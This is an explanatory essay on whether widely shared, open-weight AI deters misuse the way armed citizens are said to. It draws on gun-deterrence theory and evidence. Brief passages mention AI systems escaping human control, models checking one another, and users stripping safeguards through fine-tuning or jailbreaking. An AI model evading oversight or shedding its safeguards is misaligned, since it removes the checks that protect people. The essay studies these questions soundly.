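# Distributed AI and the armed-citizen argument for mutual deterrence

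## The argument that widely shared AI will keep itself in check

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe it will be safest when nearly everyone has it. They reason that most people mean no harm, so a well-meaning majority with capable AI will stop the few who use theirs to attack, and many of those few will not try because they expect to fail. Critics compare this with the claim that a society is safer when its citizens carry guns. They argue that armed people restrain one another only in certain circumstances, which may not include attacks with engineered germs or malicious software. The dispute matters because companies must decide whether to publish their most capable models for anyone to download, and governments must decide whether to let them.

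### From OpenAI's founding to Zuckerberg's essay

Elon Musk and Sam Altman made an early version of the argument in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that promised to make its results public and its patents free to use. According to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), the founders had already discussed over dinner whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than a large number of independent ones. They chose the large number because they believed competing systems would provide "checks and balances on each other". Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

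In *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* (2015), Levy asked Musk and Altman whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used its work. Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit. Altman replied, in an answer the magazine Elektor reprinted, that humans already protect themselves against Dr. Evil because most humans are good and their collective force contains the bad ones. He expected the same of machines, saying that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

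Altman's answer treats two separate claims as one. The first, about misuse, is that good people outnumber bad people, so the good people's AIs will contain the bad people's AIs. The second, about concentrated power, is that one dominant AI would be a disaster. Someone can fear a dominant AI as much as Altman did and still doubt that outnumbering attackers helps against every kind of attack.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, has since become the most prominent holder of the view. Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, made the case in the Wall Street Journal on July 28. Two weeks later he published a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, proposing "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He is writing about superintelligence, AI that surpasses human ability, which he expects people to be using within a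 few years.

People want different and often opposed things, so he argues that a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and could not be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers trained it. He therefore bases safety on the way democracies and markets work, rather than on one system being benevolent: "People and institutions with competing interests naturally check and balance each other". He concludes that the best course is to deliver superintelligence to everyone.

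The argument relies heavily on two thought experiments. In the first, he writes, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which would give that person an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. In the second, everyone has one, and courts would do justice more fairly and efficiently than they do today, when one side can often afford far better counsel than the other.

The other thought experiment is about computer security. If only one person had a "cybersecurity superintelligence", they could break into almost any technical system, and the world would be much less secure than it is now. If everybody had one, people would use it to harden and update every system, making them all more secure than they are today.

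In both cases, monopoly does harm and universal possession does good, but for different reasons. Opponents in a lawsuit know who they are facing, argue under common rules, and submit to a judge who can enforce the result. Equal lawyers make that contest fairer but do not make anyone less likely to sue. In the security case, there is no judge and the parties may never meet, so safety depends on the owner finding and closing a hole before an intruder arrives. The lawyer example therefore supports a claim about equal skill between opponents, while the security example also requires that equal tools help the person fixing a system more than the person breaking into it.

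Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to AI systems that might escape human control. He wants many agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) with different goals, and several leading laboratories whose models can check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He sees one way the balance could fail, which is for a self-improving AI to become so efficient that it had more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. His remedy is for several laboratories to reach that point at about the same time, and for the companies that own most of the computing power to commit the significant majority of it to people's own goals. He told Axios that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

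### Open weights and two kinds of deterrence

Distributed AI is capable AI that very many people can use for their own ends. A company can offer it as a lightly restricted service, keeping the model on its own computers so that it can watch for abuse, refuse requests or close accounts. It can instead release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, which are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on the same day as Zuckerberg's essay. Sunnetci (2026) reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* that it has 30 billion weights and runs on an ordinary Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics processor and no internet connection.

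According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, nobody can recall a model's weights after the developer publishes them, and users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own data) or jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model answers what it would normally refuse).

On July 24, 2026, thirty-two technology companies and industry organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed a joint statement urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The signatories conceded "real and distinct risks", as Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. They also argued that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to new threats, and that a world with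 only a few closed models would have single points of failure. Their claim is more modest than Altman's because they ask that defenders not fall behind attackers, without promising that good AIs will contain bad ones.

Whether distributing AI widely makes anyone safer depends partly on what it means to "stop" an attack. A bystander who tackles a robber stops a robbery in progress. Deterrence works earlier, by influencing the decision to attack, and it comes in two kinds.

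Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. A thief who sees a heavy lock on a bicycle moves on to the next one, and the owner doesn't need to know the thief was there. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by making the attacker likely to suffer for it afterwards. Drivers slow down for a speed camera because they expect a fine, so the camera must be able to read their number plates. Deterrence is mutual when each party holds back because it expects the others' defense or response to make an attack not worthwhile.

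Zuckerberg's security example fits deterrence by denial, because break-ins fail against hardened systems. Altman's remark to Levy could mean denial, punishment or plain interception, and he did not say which. The difference matters because each requires something different of the people who are supposed to check one another. Punishment, for example, requires them to identify the attacker, which denial does not.

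### The comparison with guns

David Wroe, a resident senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, drew the comparison with armed citizens to attack Zuckerberg's position. *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (Wroe, 2026) opens with the American gun-rights slogan that it takes "a good guy with a gun" to stop an armed criminal. Wroe wrote it on July 31 in answer to the Wall Street Journal op-ed, before the longer essay appeared.

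In his full text, which also ran in Open Forum as *Balance of terror*, Wroe asks readers to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth "very big guns" in the hope that the good would outshoot the bad. He doubts that such a world would become stable. During the Cold War, strategists built whole careers on working out how the United States and the Soviet Union could avoid nuclear war, and that problem had largely two players. Even if a stable balance is possible, he adds, the world might have to go through a period of "cyber and other security carnage" to reach it. He also thinks the usual case for open software, that more people checking the code will find more bugs, misses the point. Security experts worry chiefly about deliberate misuse, and a person who means harm can simply strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

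Zuckerberg compares AI users to the parts of a democratic government, not to armed citizens, and the two comparisons support the argument in different ways. A court that restrains a government has a defined power to do so, acts in public and expects obedience. Armed neighbors have no such arrangement and are restrained only by knowing that the other person might shoot. Wroe's comparison in effect raises the question of whether eight billion AI users would be more like the parts of a government or like armed neighbors.

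Some defenders of open AI do embrace the gun comparison. *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, an opinion article against regulation, argues that AI regulation and gun control rest on the same faulty reasoning. It also argues that leaving open models alone would keep the public's AI close in capability to that of large corporations, whose power only competition can check. The article is concerned with big companies rather than terrorists, so it is closer to Altman's fear of a dominant AI than to his hope about bad actors.

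The technology columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Meta's rival Anthropic, uses dragons as his analogy in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He observes that the ruling family in the television series *House of the Dragon* learned to live with its dragons by treating them with caution, and that nobody proposed giving one to every person in the name of safety. More specifically, he complains that Zuckerberg never explains how a balance of power would deal with "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic, where there may be no chance to fix the problem afterwards. The libertarian-leaning writer Adam Thierer, whose National Review article appears in The Week's round-up of reactions, *Meta*, disagrees and asks why society should not allow experimentation and address problems as they arise.

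### Scott Alexander's replies, 2015 and 2026

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered its founders in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), which opens with a fable. In the 1920s, worried elites foresee atomic weapons and fear that the first country to build one will rule the world, because a single power could corner the uranium supply. Their physicists find a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can assemble from Model T engine parts, but a builder who makes a mistake will blow up the hemisphere. The elites declare victory over atomic despotism and mail instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

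The households in the fable destroy the world through clumsiness rather than malice, so there is no attack for the neighbors to deter. Alexander's main argument doesn't require malice either. He replaces Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the machine on, so on this account openness lets the most careless person in the world decide how much testing an AI gets.

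Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. Many people would then have roughly equal systems, and the right question would be who owned them. But he worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to superhuman ability within weeks or months. Soon after the first useful AI appeared, nobody could be said to "have" the AIs. He also doubted that concentrated ownership was so great a danger. Governments break up monopolies, and a company could overpower a government only if its AI advanced too fast for officials to respond, in which case OpenAI's assumptions would also fail.

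One reply to him, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the fast jump on the grounds that knowledge grows through contact with the world, which takes time. It also relies on the state as the check, arguing that early human-level systems would use too many resources to stay hidden, so governments under public pressure could find Dr. Amoral's project with AI's help and stop it.

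By August 2026 Alexander had taken a neutral position. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* he explains that in the early years he and others expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them run a leading laboratory. Progress turned out to depend heavily on computing power and training. He writes that people who download a model can use it but cannot develop it further, and that the best closed models stay about six months ahead of the best open ones.

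Misuse troubles Alexander more. Using slogans from the gun debate, he says open-weight supporters argue that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI" and that good people can defend themselves with the same models. He would be shocked if they turned out to be right. He still sees no reason to campaign for a ban in advance, because he expects governments to ignore the danger until the first real harm and then react hard, well before crime with open models could ruin a society. He concedes that the small warning attack might never come, because biological attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast. His forecast relies on frightened governments to protect people, though he is willing to let others test whether good people with AI could do it.

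### The opposing argument in steps

Critics of distributed AI seldom set their case out formally. Reduced to its premises, it runs:

1. People who hold dangerous weapons deter one another only under certain conditions. Roughly, the victim can block or answer an attack, someone can identify the attacker, the attacker has something to lose, and a single failure does bounded harm.
2. Biological and cyber attacks that AI makes possible, or much easier, break one or more of those conditions.
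3. Therefore, giving capable AI to everyone does not produce mutual deterrence against those attacks.

The conclusion follows if each condition in premise 1 is necessary. It covers only two kinds of attack and does not challenge Zuckerberg's point about lawyers. It also does not imply that governments should restrict anything, since restriction might bring worse dangers.

Few openly dispute Premise 1. Wroe relies on it when he recalls how hard stability was with two nuclear powers. Zuckerberg's word "naturally" suggests that competing people need no special conditions to check one another, yet he also sets a demanding condition: society must always give its defenders greater power and resources than the people they hold in check. *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* calls for a level playing field instead, so the disagreement is over which conditions matter.

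The sharpest dispute is over premise 2, and positions differ between cyberattacks and biological attacks. Zuckerberg rejects the premise for cyberattacks because he expects widely shared AI to make every system harder to break into, and the signatories of the July statement lean toward the same view. Wroe and Newton accept it for cyberattacks. Alexander expects such attacks to cause billions of dollars in damage but no collapse. For biological attacks, Zuckerberg doesn't claim that equally armed parties would restrain one another, and he relies mainly on faster cures and controls on physical materials. Wroe sees this as an admission and argues that if the strategy needs an exemption for the most dangerous use, it can't be very reliable for the more immediate ones.

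Some people could accept the conclusion and still want AI in everyone's hands. Altman could still fear a single dominant system, and Zuckerberg could still worry about centralization. Wroe answers that they offer a false choice, since the alternative to unrestricted access is regulation by accountable, elected governments, and nobody proposes to cut off individuals while governments take all they like. Alexander concedes more to the open-weight side. He writes that only a model people can download is truly their own property, and that without one they have fewer and harder ways to stay free.

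## What makes armed people deter one another

The case against distributed AI assumes that armed people deter one another only under certain conditions. The condition people mention most often is parity, or rough equality in what the parties can do to one another. Those who want a level playing field in AI have something like this in mind.

The idea predates the revolver. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes claimed that nature has made people nearly equal. He knew that some are stronger than others, but argued that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger.

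Hobbes thought this equality led to conflict. People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want a thing they cannot share, they become enemies. Each has reason to distrust the other, and the most reasonable protection is to overpower the other before he becomes a threat. Hobbes concluded that people live in a condition of war unless they have a common ruler, so he argued that they should have one.

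### The gun as equalizer

Modern defenders of gun ownership start from the differences in strength that Hobbes played down, and they reach a more hopeful conclusion. Someone facing an intruder at night has no time to gather allies. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, the philosopher Michael Huemer gives the example of a woman whose unstable ex-husband has abused her before and outweighs her by 70 pounds. The police will not keep a car outside her house all night. If the law stops both of them from buying guns, Huemer argues, she is at his mercy. A gun would make most of his extra weight irrelevant, which is why people call guns equalizers.

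Huemer is concerned with one woman's safety, whereas Daniel Polsby, a law professor at Northwestern University, considered whole populations in Reason's *Equal Protection*, which he wrote while Western governments were arguing over an arms embargo on Bosnia. He argued that the number of weapons in a place has little to do with how much violence happens there. People attack when they gain more from violence than from the alternatives, and they gain most when some can use force much more effectively than others. He pointed out that Serbia made a deal with Croatia after some fighting because the Croats had enough arms to make peace attractive, while the Bosnian Muslims, who had few arms, became the war's chief victims.

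Polsby's best example is the California gold rush. After 1848, many thousands of prospectors spread over some 30,000 square miles of mountains where there were no police. The military governor had also annulled Mexican land law without replacing it. Nearly all the prospectors carried firearms or kept them handy. The economist John Umbeck, on whose research Polsby relies, found very little violence among them and thought this was because they were about equally armed. Polsby also cites the Oklahoma Land Rush of 1889, when settlers, most of them armed, claimed valuable land with almost no bloodshed.

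Polsby grants that other armed populations have been violent. He picked cases where peace held, so they show that heavily armed strangers can get along, but not how often they do. They also don't show that equality kept the peace, and his own account of how people decide to attack gives reason to doubt that it did.

### When an attack is worth making

Polsby assumes that people who calculate will not attack once the expected value of attacking falls to the value of doing nothing. His rule needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds and *G* what the attacker gains if it does. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker suffers for it, and *C* how much that would cost him. An attack is worth making when

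*p* × *G* > *q* × *C*

Suppose a robber wants a cash box containing $2,000. He thinks he has a 60% chance of getting it, so the attempt is worth $1,200 to him. He also sees a 10% chance of getting shot or jailed, an outcome he would pay $8,000 to avoid, so the expected punishment is $800. He attacks because the expected gain is larger than the expected punishment.

If the shopkeeper bolts the box to the floor and halves the robber's chance of success, he deters the robber by denial, because the expected gain falls to $600, less than the expected punishment of $800. The shopkeeper could instead deter him by punishment, by keeping a gun under the counter. If the gun doubles the chance of punishment to 20%, the expected punishment rises to $1,600, more than the expected gain of $1,200. In practice a gun may deter in both ways, since it can stop the robbery as well as hurt the robber.

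Deterrence by punishment fails if either *q* or *C* is zero. A robber who is certain that nobody can shoot or identify him will try for the box even with only a 1% chance of getting it. So will a robber who doesn't care whether he lives. Harsher sentences deter neither man, because the first never expects to serve one and the second has nothing a court could take away. The shopkeeper can deter either man only by making success so unlikely that the attempt isn't worth the trouble.

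Equal weapons help deter an attack only if they change the attacker's chances of success or punishment, and they may not change either very much. For example, a weak man whose loyal brothers would avenge him may be safer than a strong man with nobody to avenge him.

The rule also assumes that doing nothing carries no risk. That is roughly true for a robber who is still at home, but doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice for someone already facing an armed opponent, which changes the calculation considerably.

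### The householder and the burglar

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining and threats first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. The householder can reason the same way, so each has a reason to shoot first even though they are equally armed and neither wants a fight.

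The robber's sums show how fear can have this effect. With the box bolted down, attacking would cost him $200 more on average than it gained him, so he stayed at home. Suppose instead that he is already in the shop, cannot safely leave, and sees a 5% chance that the shopkeeper is about to shoot him. If he still puts the cost of being shot at $8,000, waiting costs him $400 on average. Attacking at once costs him only $200 if it removes that danger, so he now attacks out of fear, even though the shopkeeper had deterred him before.

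A first-strike advantage is what an armed person gains by attacking first. It is largest when the first attack leaves the victim unable to respond, as a well-aimed bullet usually does. Schelling used the gun, the Old West's "equalizer", to explain why this mattered for nuclear weapons. The gun let either man kill the other, but "it did not assure that both would be killed". If each man knew he would live long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, neither would gain by drawing first or have much reason to fear that the other might.

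Schelling concluded that mutual deterrence requires a stable balance, not just an equal one. The balance is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. He therefore counted the weapons that would survive an attack, not all the weapons each side owned. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving one. A side can even have reason to want its enemy's weapons to be safe. Polsby quotes Schelling's recollection that Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, told Congress he would prefer the Soviet Union to put its missiles in hardened underground silos, because exposed missiles invited attack and gave their owners a reason to fire early.

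Schelling also checked whether fear builds on itself as the burglar story suggests. He set up a game where each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it makes a surprise attack, −0.5 if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best result for both, but he then gave each side a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by accident.

When that probability is 20% for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. When it is 80% for each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The threshold is one minus the value of a successful surprise attack, or 50% in this game. Below it, calm players do not start a war out of worry about what the other is thinking, because each can see that the other is not frightened enough to shoot. Above it, they attack at once, and one unreliable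 side is enough to cause this, however steady the other is.

A first-strike advantage also makes peace in the game more fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, the tipping point would fall to 10%, so peace could survive far less madness or error. If it were worth more than peace, both sides would attack even if neither ever made a mistake.

People who shoot from nerves behave differently. A householder's visible fright makes the burglar more nervous, which frightens the householder further, and a shot becomes more likely with each look they exchange. Schelling found that careful decision-makers could get into a similar spiral if they relied on imperfect warnings. A sentry who fires at fainter signs of danger will miss fewer attacks, but he will also fire more often when there is no attack. That makes him more dangerous to the sentry on the other side, who then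 has reason to fire at fainter signs too. Schelling observed that two armed watchmen patrolling the same building would both be better off with an enforceable agreement to be slower to shoot.

Polsby saw that any of his gold miners could kill another before the victim could shoot back, so he asked why they were not like two nuclear powers that had yet to protect their weapons from a first strike. He suggested that the community would punish the killer, since the dead man could not. He cited the historian Roger McGrath, who described how "vigilance committees" in two gold-rush towns punished wrongful violence when the authorities failed to do so. Both towns had very little theft, robbery or burglary, though their police and courts were notoriously poor. Polsby contrasted these towns with city neighborhoods that have plenty of guns but weak social ties, where people do not expect anyone to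 punish a wrong.

This is a good answer to Schelling, but it makes the equalizer much less important. If a killer fears the neighbors rather than his victim, it matters little whether he and his victim were equally armed. To deter him, the neighbors need to know who he is, survive the killing, and be able to overpower him. A stranger who could shoot a miner from the next valley and disappear would have had little to fear from a committee.

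### What a lead is worth

Even where equality helps, people who start with equal weapons may not keep them equal for long. One of them can spend more time on weapons and less on work, and the outcome depends on how much advantage that gives. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked when a society without a ruler can last under this kind of competition. He defined anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He did not regard this as chaos, and his examples in a later book chapter with the same title (2009) included Prohibition-era gangs, territorial animals, and miners facing claim jumpers in the California gold rush.

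Everyone in such a system divides their effort between producing things and fighting over them. If two parties put efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, the first party's chance of winning is

*F*₁<sup>*m*</sup> / (*F*₁<sup>*m*</sup> + *F*₂<sup>*m*</sup>)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of fighting, or how strongly a lead in effort affects the odds. Equal efforts give each party a 50% chance whatever the value of *m*. A party that puts in twice its opponent's effort wins 59% of the time when *m* is 0.5, 67% when it is 1, and 89% when it is 3. (In the last case, two cubed is eight, so the chance is eight in nine.)

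Hirshleifer found that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if everyone's income stays high enough to survive on. A miner who doubles his fighting effort but improves his odds by only nine percentage points may decide he is better off digging. When decisiveness (*m*) is high, a modest lead wins almost everything, and the loser has less to fight with next time. Anarchy then gives way to a hierarchy or to a formless disorder that he called "amorphy".

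Hirshleifer's result depends on treating each contestant as a single actor. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Kjell Hausken (2006) modeled groups whose members may be tempted to leave the fighting to others, and reached the opposite result. In his model, people keep both fighting and producing even when decisiveness is high, though the arrangement gradually becomes easier to upset. Low decisiveness is therefore not a general requirement for peace among armed groups. It may matter more among individuals, who have nobody to leave the fighting to.

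Decisiveness is different from offense-dominance, which means that attacking takes less effort than defending. Hirshleifer's formula is the same for attacker and defender, and *m* measures only how much a lead matters to whoever has it. To give either side an advantage, one would have to multiply the attacker's effort by some factor before putting it into the formula. If *m* is 1 and both sides make the same effort, the attacker wins 67% of the time when that factor is 2 and 33% when it is one half. A castle siege can be highly decisive, because the side with somewhat more force takes everything, even though the walls give the defender a large advantage.

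Neither quantity reflects who moves first, which was Schelling's concern. A revolver makes strength matter much less than it does in a fistfight, which is the effect the name "equalizer" describes, but it also gives a large advantage to whoever draws first.

### McMahan's arms race

The philosopher Jeff McMahan compared private gun ownership to an arms race in *Why Gun 'Control' Is Not Enough* (New York Times, December 2012). A person who buys a gun may become safer, but people without guns become comparatively more vulnerable and so have a reason to buy guns too. McMahan also argued, in a passage reprinted by the law blog Turtle Talk (2012), that when most citizens are armed, criminals work to be better armed, more efficient with their guns and readier to use them. Each purchase can make sense for the buyer, yet everyone can end up less safe than if nobody had bought a gun.

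Criminals who are quicker to shoot also make Schelling's problem worse, because their victims have more reason to shoot early. Even weapons bought purely for defense can alarm other people. *Guns and Genocide, version 96.12b*, a Duck of Minerva blog post, gives the example of a minority that collects weapons for fear of genocide. The majority may take the weapons as proof that the minority intends to attack. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

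McMahan concluded that the United States should ban private guns entirely or almost entirely. In *Liberal Democracies and Armed Insurrections*, the philosopher Samir Chopra (2012) rejected the ban but agreed with McMahan that guns lack the political benefits their keenest advocates claim.

McMahan (2015), in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, applied the idea of armed deterrence to prisons. Inmates live among an unusually high proportion of violent people, and guards cannot always be there to protect them. If guns made people safer by deterring attacks, he argued, prisoners with guns and no guards should be safer than prisoners with guards and no guns. He thought this plainly false, especially for any prisoner who had no gun when others did.

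Allen Buchanan and Lance Stell replied in *McMahan's Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment* that prisons are a poor model for the rest of society. Prisons hold a much higher proportion of people who have committed murder or assault, and the authorities control them tightly enough to enforce a gun ban. Buchanan and Stell argued that a ban outside prison would leave guns with people who ignore the law and create a black market to supply them. Even if everyone would be safer in a world without private guns, trying to create that world would not necessarily make them safer.

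Polsby made a related objection when Americans privately owned some 200 million firearms. He argued that criminals would try hardest to keep their guns because they plan on hostile encounters, whereas other people only might face one. Huemer replied to McMahan that a gun ban could lower the average person's risk while raising it for people like the woman with the violent ex-husband.

These are serious objections to a ban, but they do not answer the arms-race argument, because an arms race may be harmful even when nobody has a good way to end it. If guns are less dangerous among people who have little wish to attack, as Buchanan and Stell's remark about inmates suggests, then some of the peace in an armed town comes from its inhabitants' lack of interest in violence, and people may wrongly credit the guns for it. Buchanan and Stell don't pursue this implication for deterrence.

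### A gun that works only in self-defense

In his science-fiction novel *The Weapon Shops of Isher* (1951), A. E. van Vogt imagines a weapon that would avoid both the arms race and the burglar's problem. The novel's shops sell advanced guns to the subjects of an empire under the slogan "The right to buy weapons is the right to be free". Michael Grossberg reads the novel as a drama about how self-defense supports personal freedom in *The right of self-defense*, an appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society.

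But its guns are very different from real ones. Fantasy Literature's *The Weapon Shops of Isher by A.E. van Vogt* notes that only the buyer can use one, and only for self-defense and approved hunting. Schlock Value's *The Weapons Shop* (2020) adds that the guns shield their users from other laser guns, and that the shops can detect and keep out anyone who intends harm.

Suppose Schelling's householder and burglar both had such guns and knew it. Neither could use his gun to start a fight, so neither would need to shoot first for fear that the other would. McMahan's arms race would also stop, because one person's gun would no longer make anyone else less safe. This doesn't require parity, since a man with ten of these guns would be no threat to a neighbor who had none.

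An Isher gun has to distinguish attack from defense, which is difficult. Schelling observed that "self-defense" becomes ambiguous when a person is only trying to avoid being shot in self-defense. If the gun allowed its owner to fire at someone who merely seemed about to shoot, the burglar's problem would return. Van Vogt avoids this by inventing a device that always judges correctly. Real guns fire for whoever pulls the trigger, so restraint in a real armed society has to come from something other than the gun.

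The novel is also about citizens and their rulers. SurvivalBlog, a website about emergency preparedness, reproduces a passage in which a character called Lucy explains that millions of people know they can go to a weapon shop, and that those who might enslave them hold back because it is dangerous to push people too far. She calls the result "a great balance". Later in the passage, her companion Cayle is bitterly disappointed to learn that someone with a gun must still find the nerve to resist. This limits deterrence, because an attacker who expects his victim to give in has no reason to worry about the victim's gun.

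### Four conditions for mutual deterrence

The first premise of the case against distributed AI includes four roughly stated conditions. The arguments about guns and surprise attack clarify what each one requires. The list combines points from these writers, none of whom presents it in this form.

1. **The victim can block or answer the attack.** Other people may answer on the victim's behalf, as the vigilance committees did, but they must survive the first blow and the attacker must expect them to act.
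2. **Someone can identify the attacker.** They must do so with enough confidence to respond, and while a response is still possible.
3. **The attacker has something to lose.** He must also care about losing it and be calm enough to take it into account.
4. **One failure does bounded harm.** When deterrence fails, the damage must be small enough for the community to survive it and respond.

The first three come from the decision rule and Schelling's correction to it. Blocking an attack lowers its chance of success. Identifying the attacker makes it possible to punish him, and the punishment matters to him if he has something to lose. Being able to retaliate after a first blow also removes much of the reason to strike early.

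A good enough defense can make up for the lack of the second and third conditions. The shield on an Isher gun would stop a shot from an unknown attacker, or from one who didn't care whether he lived. Few real defenses are that good. Where attacks often get through, deterrence depends heavily on the threat of punishment, which doesn't work if the attacker is unknown or has nothing to lose. Parity helps only when it gives the victim, or the victim's allies, the means to block an attack or retaliate, so it is not on the list.

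Bounded harm is a condition for relying on deterrence safely. Deterrence can exist without it, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union, where the scale of the destruction they faced was part of what deterred them. Schelling allowed for attacks made in error or against the attacker's own interests, and any system that depends on threats will sometimes fail for such reasons. Stopping 999 of every 1,000 would-be attackers is a good result if the last one kills one person, but a catastrophe if the last one kills a million. The danger grows with the number of people able to attack, because deterrence has more chances to fail.

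Even some strong supporters of private weapons recognize that it matters how far a weapon's effects spread. *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Weapon Control* would permit any weapon that a person can use purely in defense. A bazooka passes this test because its user can confine its force to the people he aims at. A weapon whose effects kept spreading after they reached the target would fail, even if its owner wanted only to defend himself.

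## Whether armed citizens deter attack in practice

Polsby chose his gold camps because they were peaceful. Other researchers have looked for deterrence without selecting peaceful cases. They have asked criminals how they choose victims and compared crime in American states before and after more people could legally carry guns.

### What criminals say about armed victims

In a survey published in 1986, James Wright and Peter Rossi interviewed felons in ten American state prison systems, and 56% said that criminals would not attack someone they knew to be armed. Prisoners worried most about armed victims in the states where most civilians owned guns. *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (John Lott and David Mustard, 1996) cites the survey and adds that residents were at home during almost half the burglaries in Canada and Britain, but only 13% of those in the United States.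 American burglars told interviewers that they avoided late-night burglaries because "that's the way to get shot".

So some criminals avoid people who may be armed. But a burglar who fears a gun may wait until the family goes out and then burgle the house. The family benefits greatly from not meeting him, but the crime still happens. Countries differ in much besides guns, so the gap in burglaries of occupied homes may have other causes. Guns are also worth stealing, and Parker notes in *Guns in Public* that thefts of guns from vehicles rise after states relax their carrying laws.

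Counts of defensive gun use don't show whether armed citizens deter attack either. Lott and Mustard report one estimate, by the gun researcher Philip Cook, of 80,000 to 82,000 defensive uses a year during assaults, robberies and household burglaries. Another, by Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz, is as high as 2.5 million, about thirty times as many. Both figures cover confrontations that had already begun, so deterrence had failed even when the gun then saved the victim. A deterred attack leaves no incident to count, and in *Firearms and Violence* (2005) the National Research Council could say only that firearms defend against and deter an "unknown number" of violent acts each year.

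### Lott and Mustard's study

Lott and Mustard therefore looked for evidence of deterrence in crime rates. They studied "shall-issue" laws, which require the authorities to give a permit to carry a concealed handgun to any applicant without a criminal record or a history of significant mental illness. Nine states had such laws in 1986, and 31 had them a decade later. Because the guns are hidden, a robber cannot tell who has one, so people who carry may also protect people who don't.

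The two economists used yearly crime figures for 3,054 counties from 1977 to 1992, a period in which ten states adopted the laws. They compared crime with and without a law in force, adjusting for arrest rates, income, population density, residents' age, sex and race, lasting differences between counties, and nationwide changes from year to year. Before these adjustments, murder rates were about a third lower where the laws applied. After them, murders were 8.5% lower, rapes 5% lower and aggravated assaults 7% lower.

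Property crimes rose, and Lott and Mustard calculated that there would have been 2.7% more of them if the remaining states had adopted the laws. They took the rise as a sign that criminals had switched to theft by stealth, where they were unlikely to meet anyone with a gun. In the version published in 1997, they estimated that the laws would have prevented about 1,500 murders a year in the states without them.

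A switch from violent crime to property crime would be good evidence of deterrence, because a general improvement in public order would not cause it. But the switch appeared in only some of their calculations. Property crime also fell when they allowed each state its own long-run trend, or used figures for whole states instead of counties. Violent crime mostly fell further than property crime, so some of the effect may remain, but these results no longer show a clear switch from one to the other.

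Lott and Mustard's results for robbery are also awkward. The critic Doug Weil argued that concealed guns should affect street robbery most, because it happens between strangers in public, while many murders and rapes happen inside homes, where a carry permit makes no difference. Yet the estimated fall in robbery was only about 2%. When Lott and Mustard reclassified Maine or Virginia, whose laws were hard to categorize, they could no longer distinguish that fall from zero. They replied that official robbery figures include bank robberies and other kinds that the laws would hardly affect. That could explain a weak result for robbery, but killings at home should weaken the result for murder in the same way, and murder showed the largest fall.

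### The evidence since 1997

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on scientific questions, reviewed this research in 2004. It found "no credible evidence" that right-to-carry laws either decrease or increase violent crime, according to the National Academies' *Data on Firearms and Violence Too Weak to Settle Policy Debates* (2004). *The Impact of Right to Carry Laws and the NRC Report* (2014) recounts that 15 of the panel's 16 academic members thought the research inadequate to decide the question, while one thought the data showed a fall in murder. The majority thought existing data and methods could not reliably detect even a large effect, so their finding did not rule one out.

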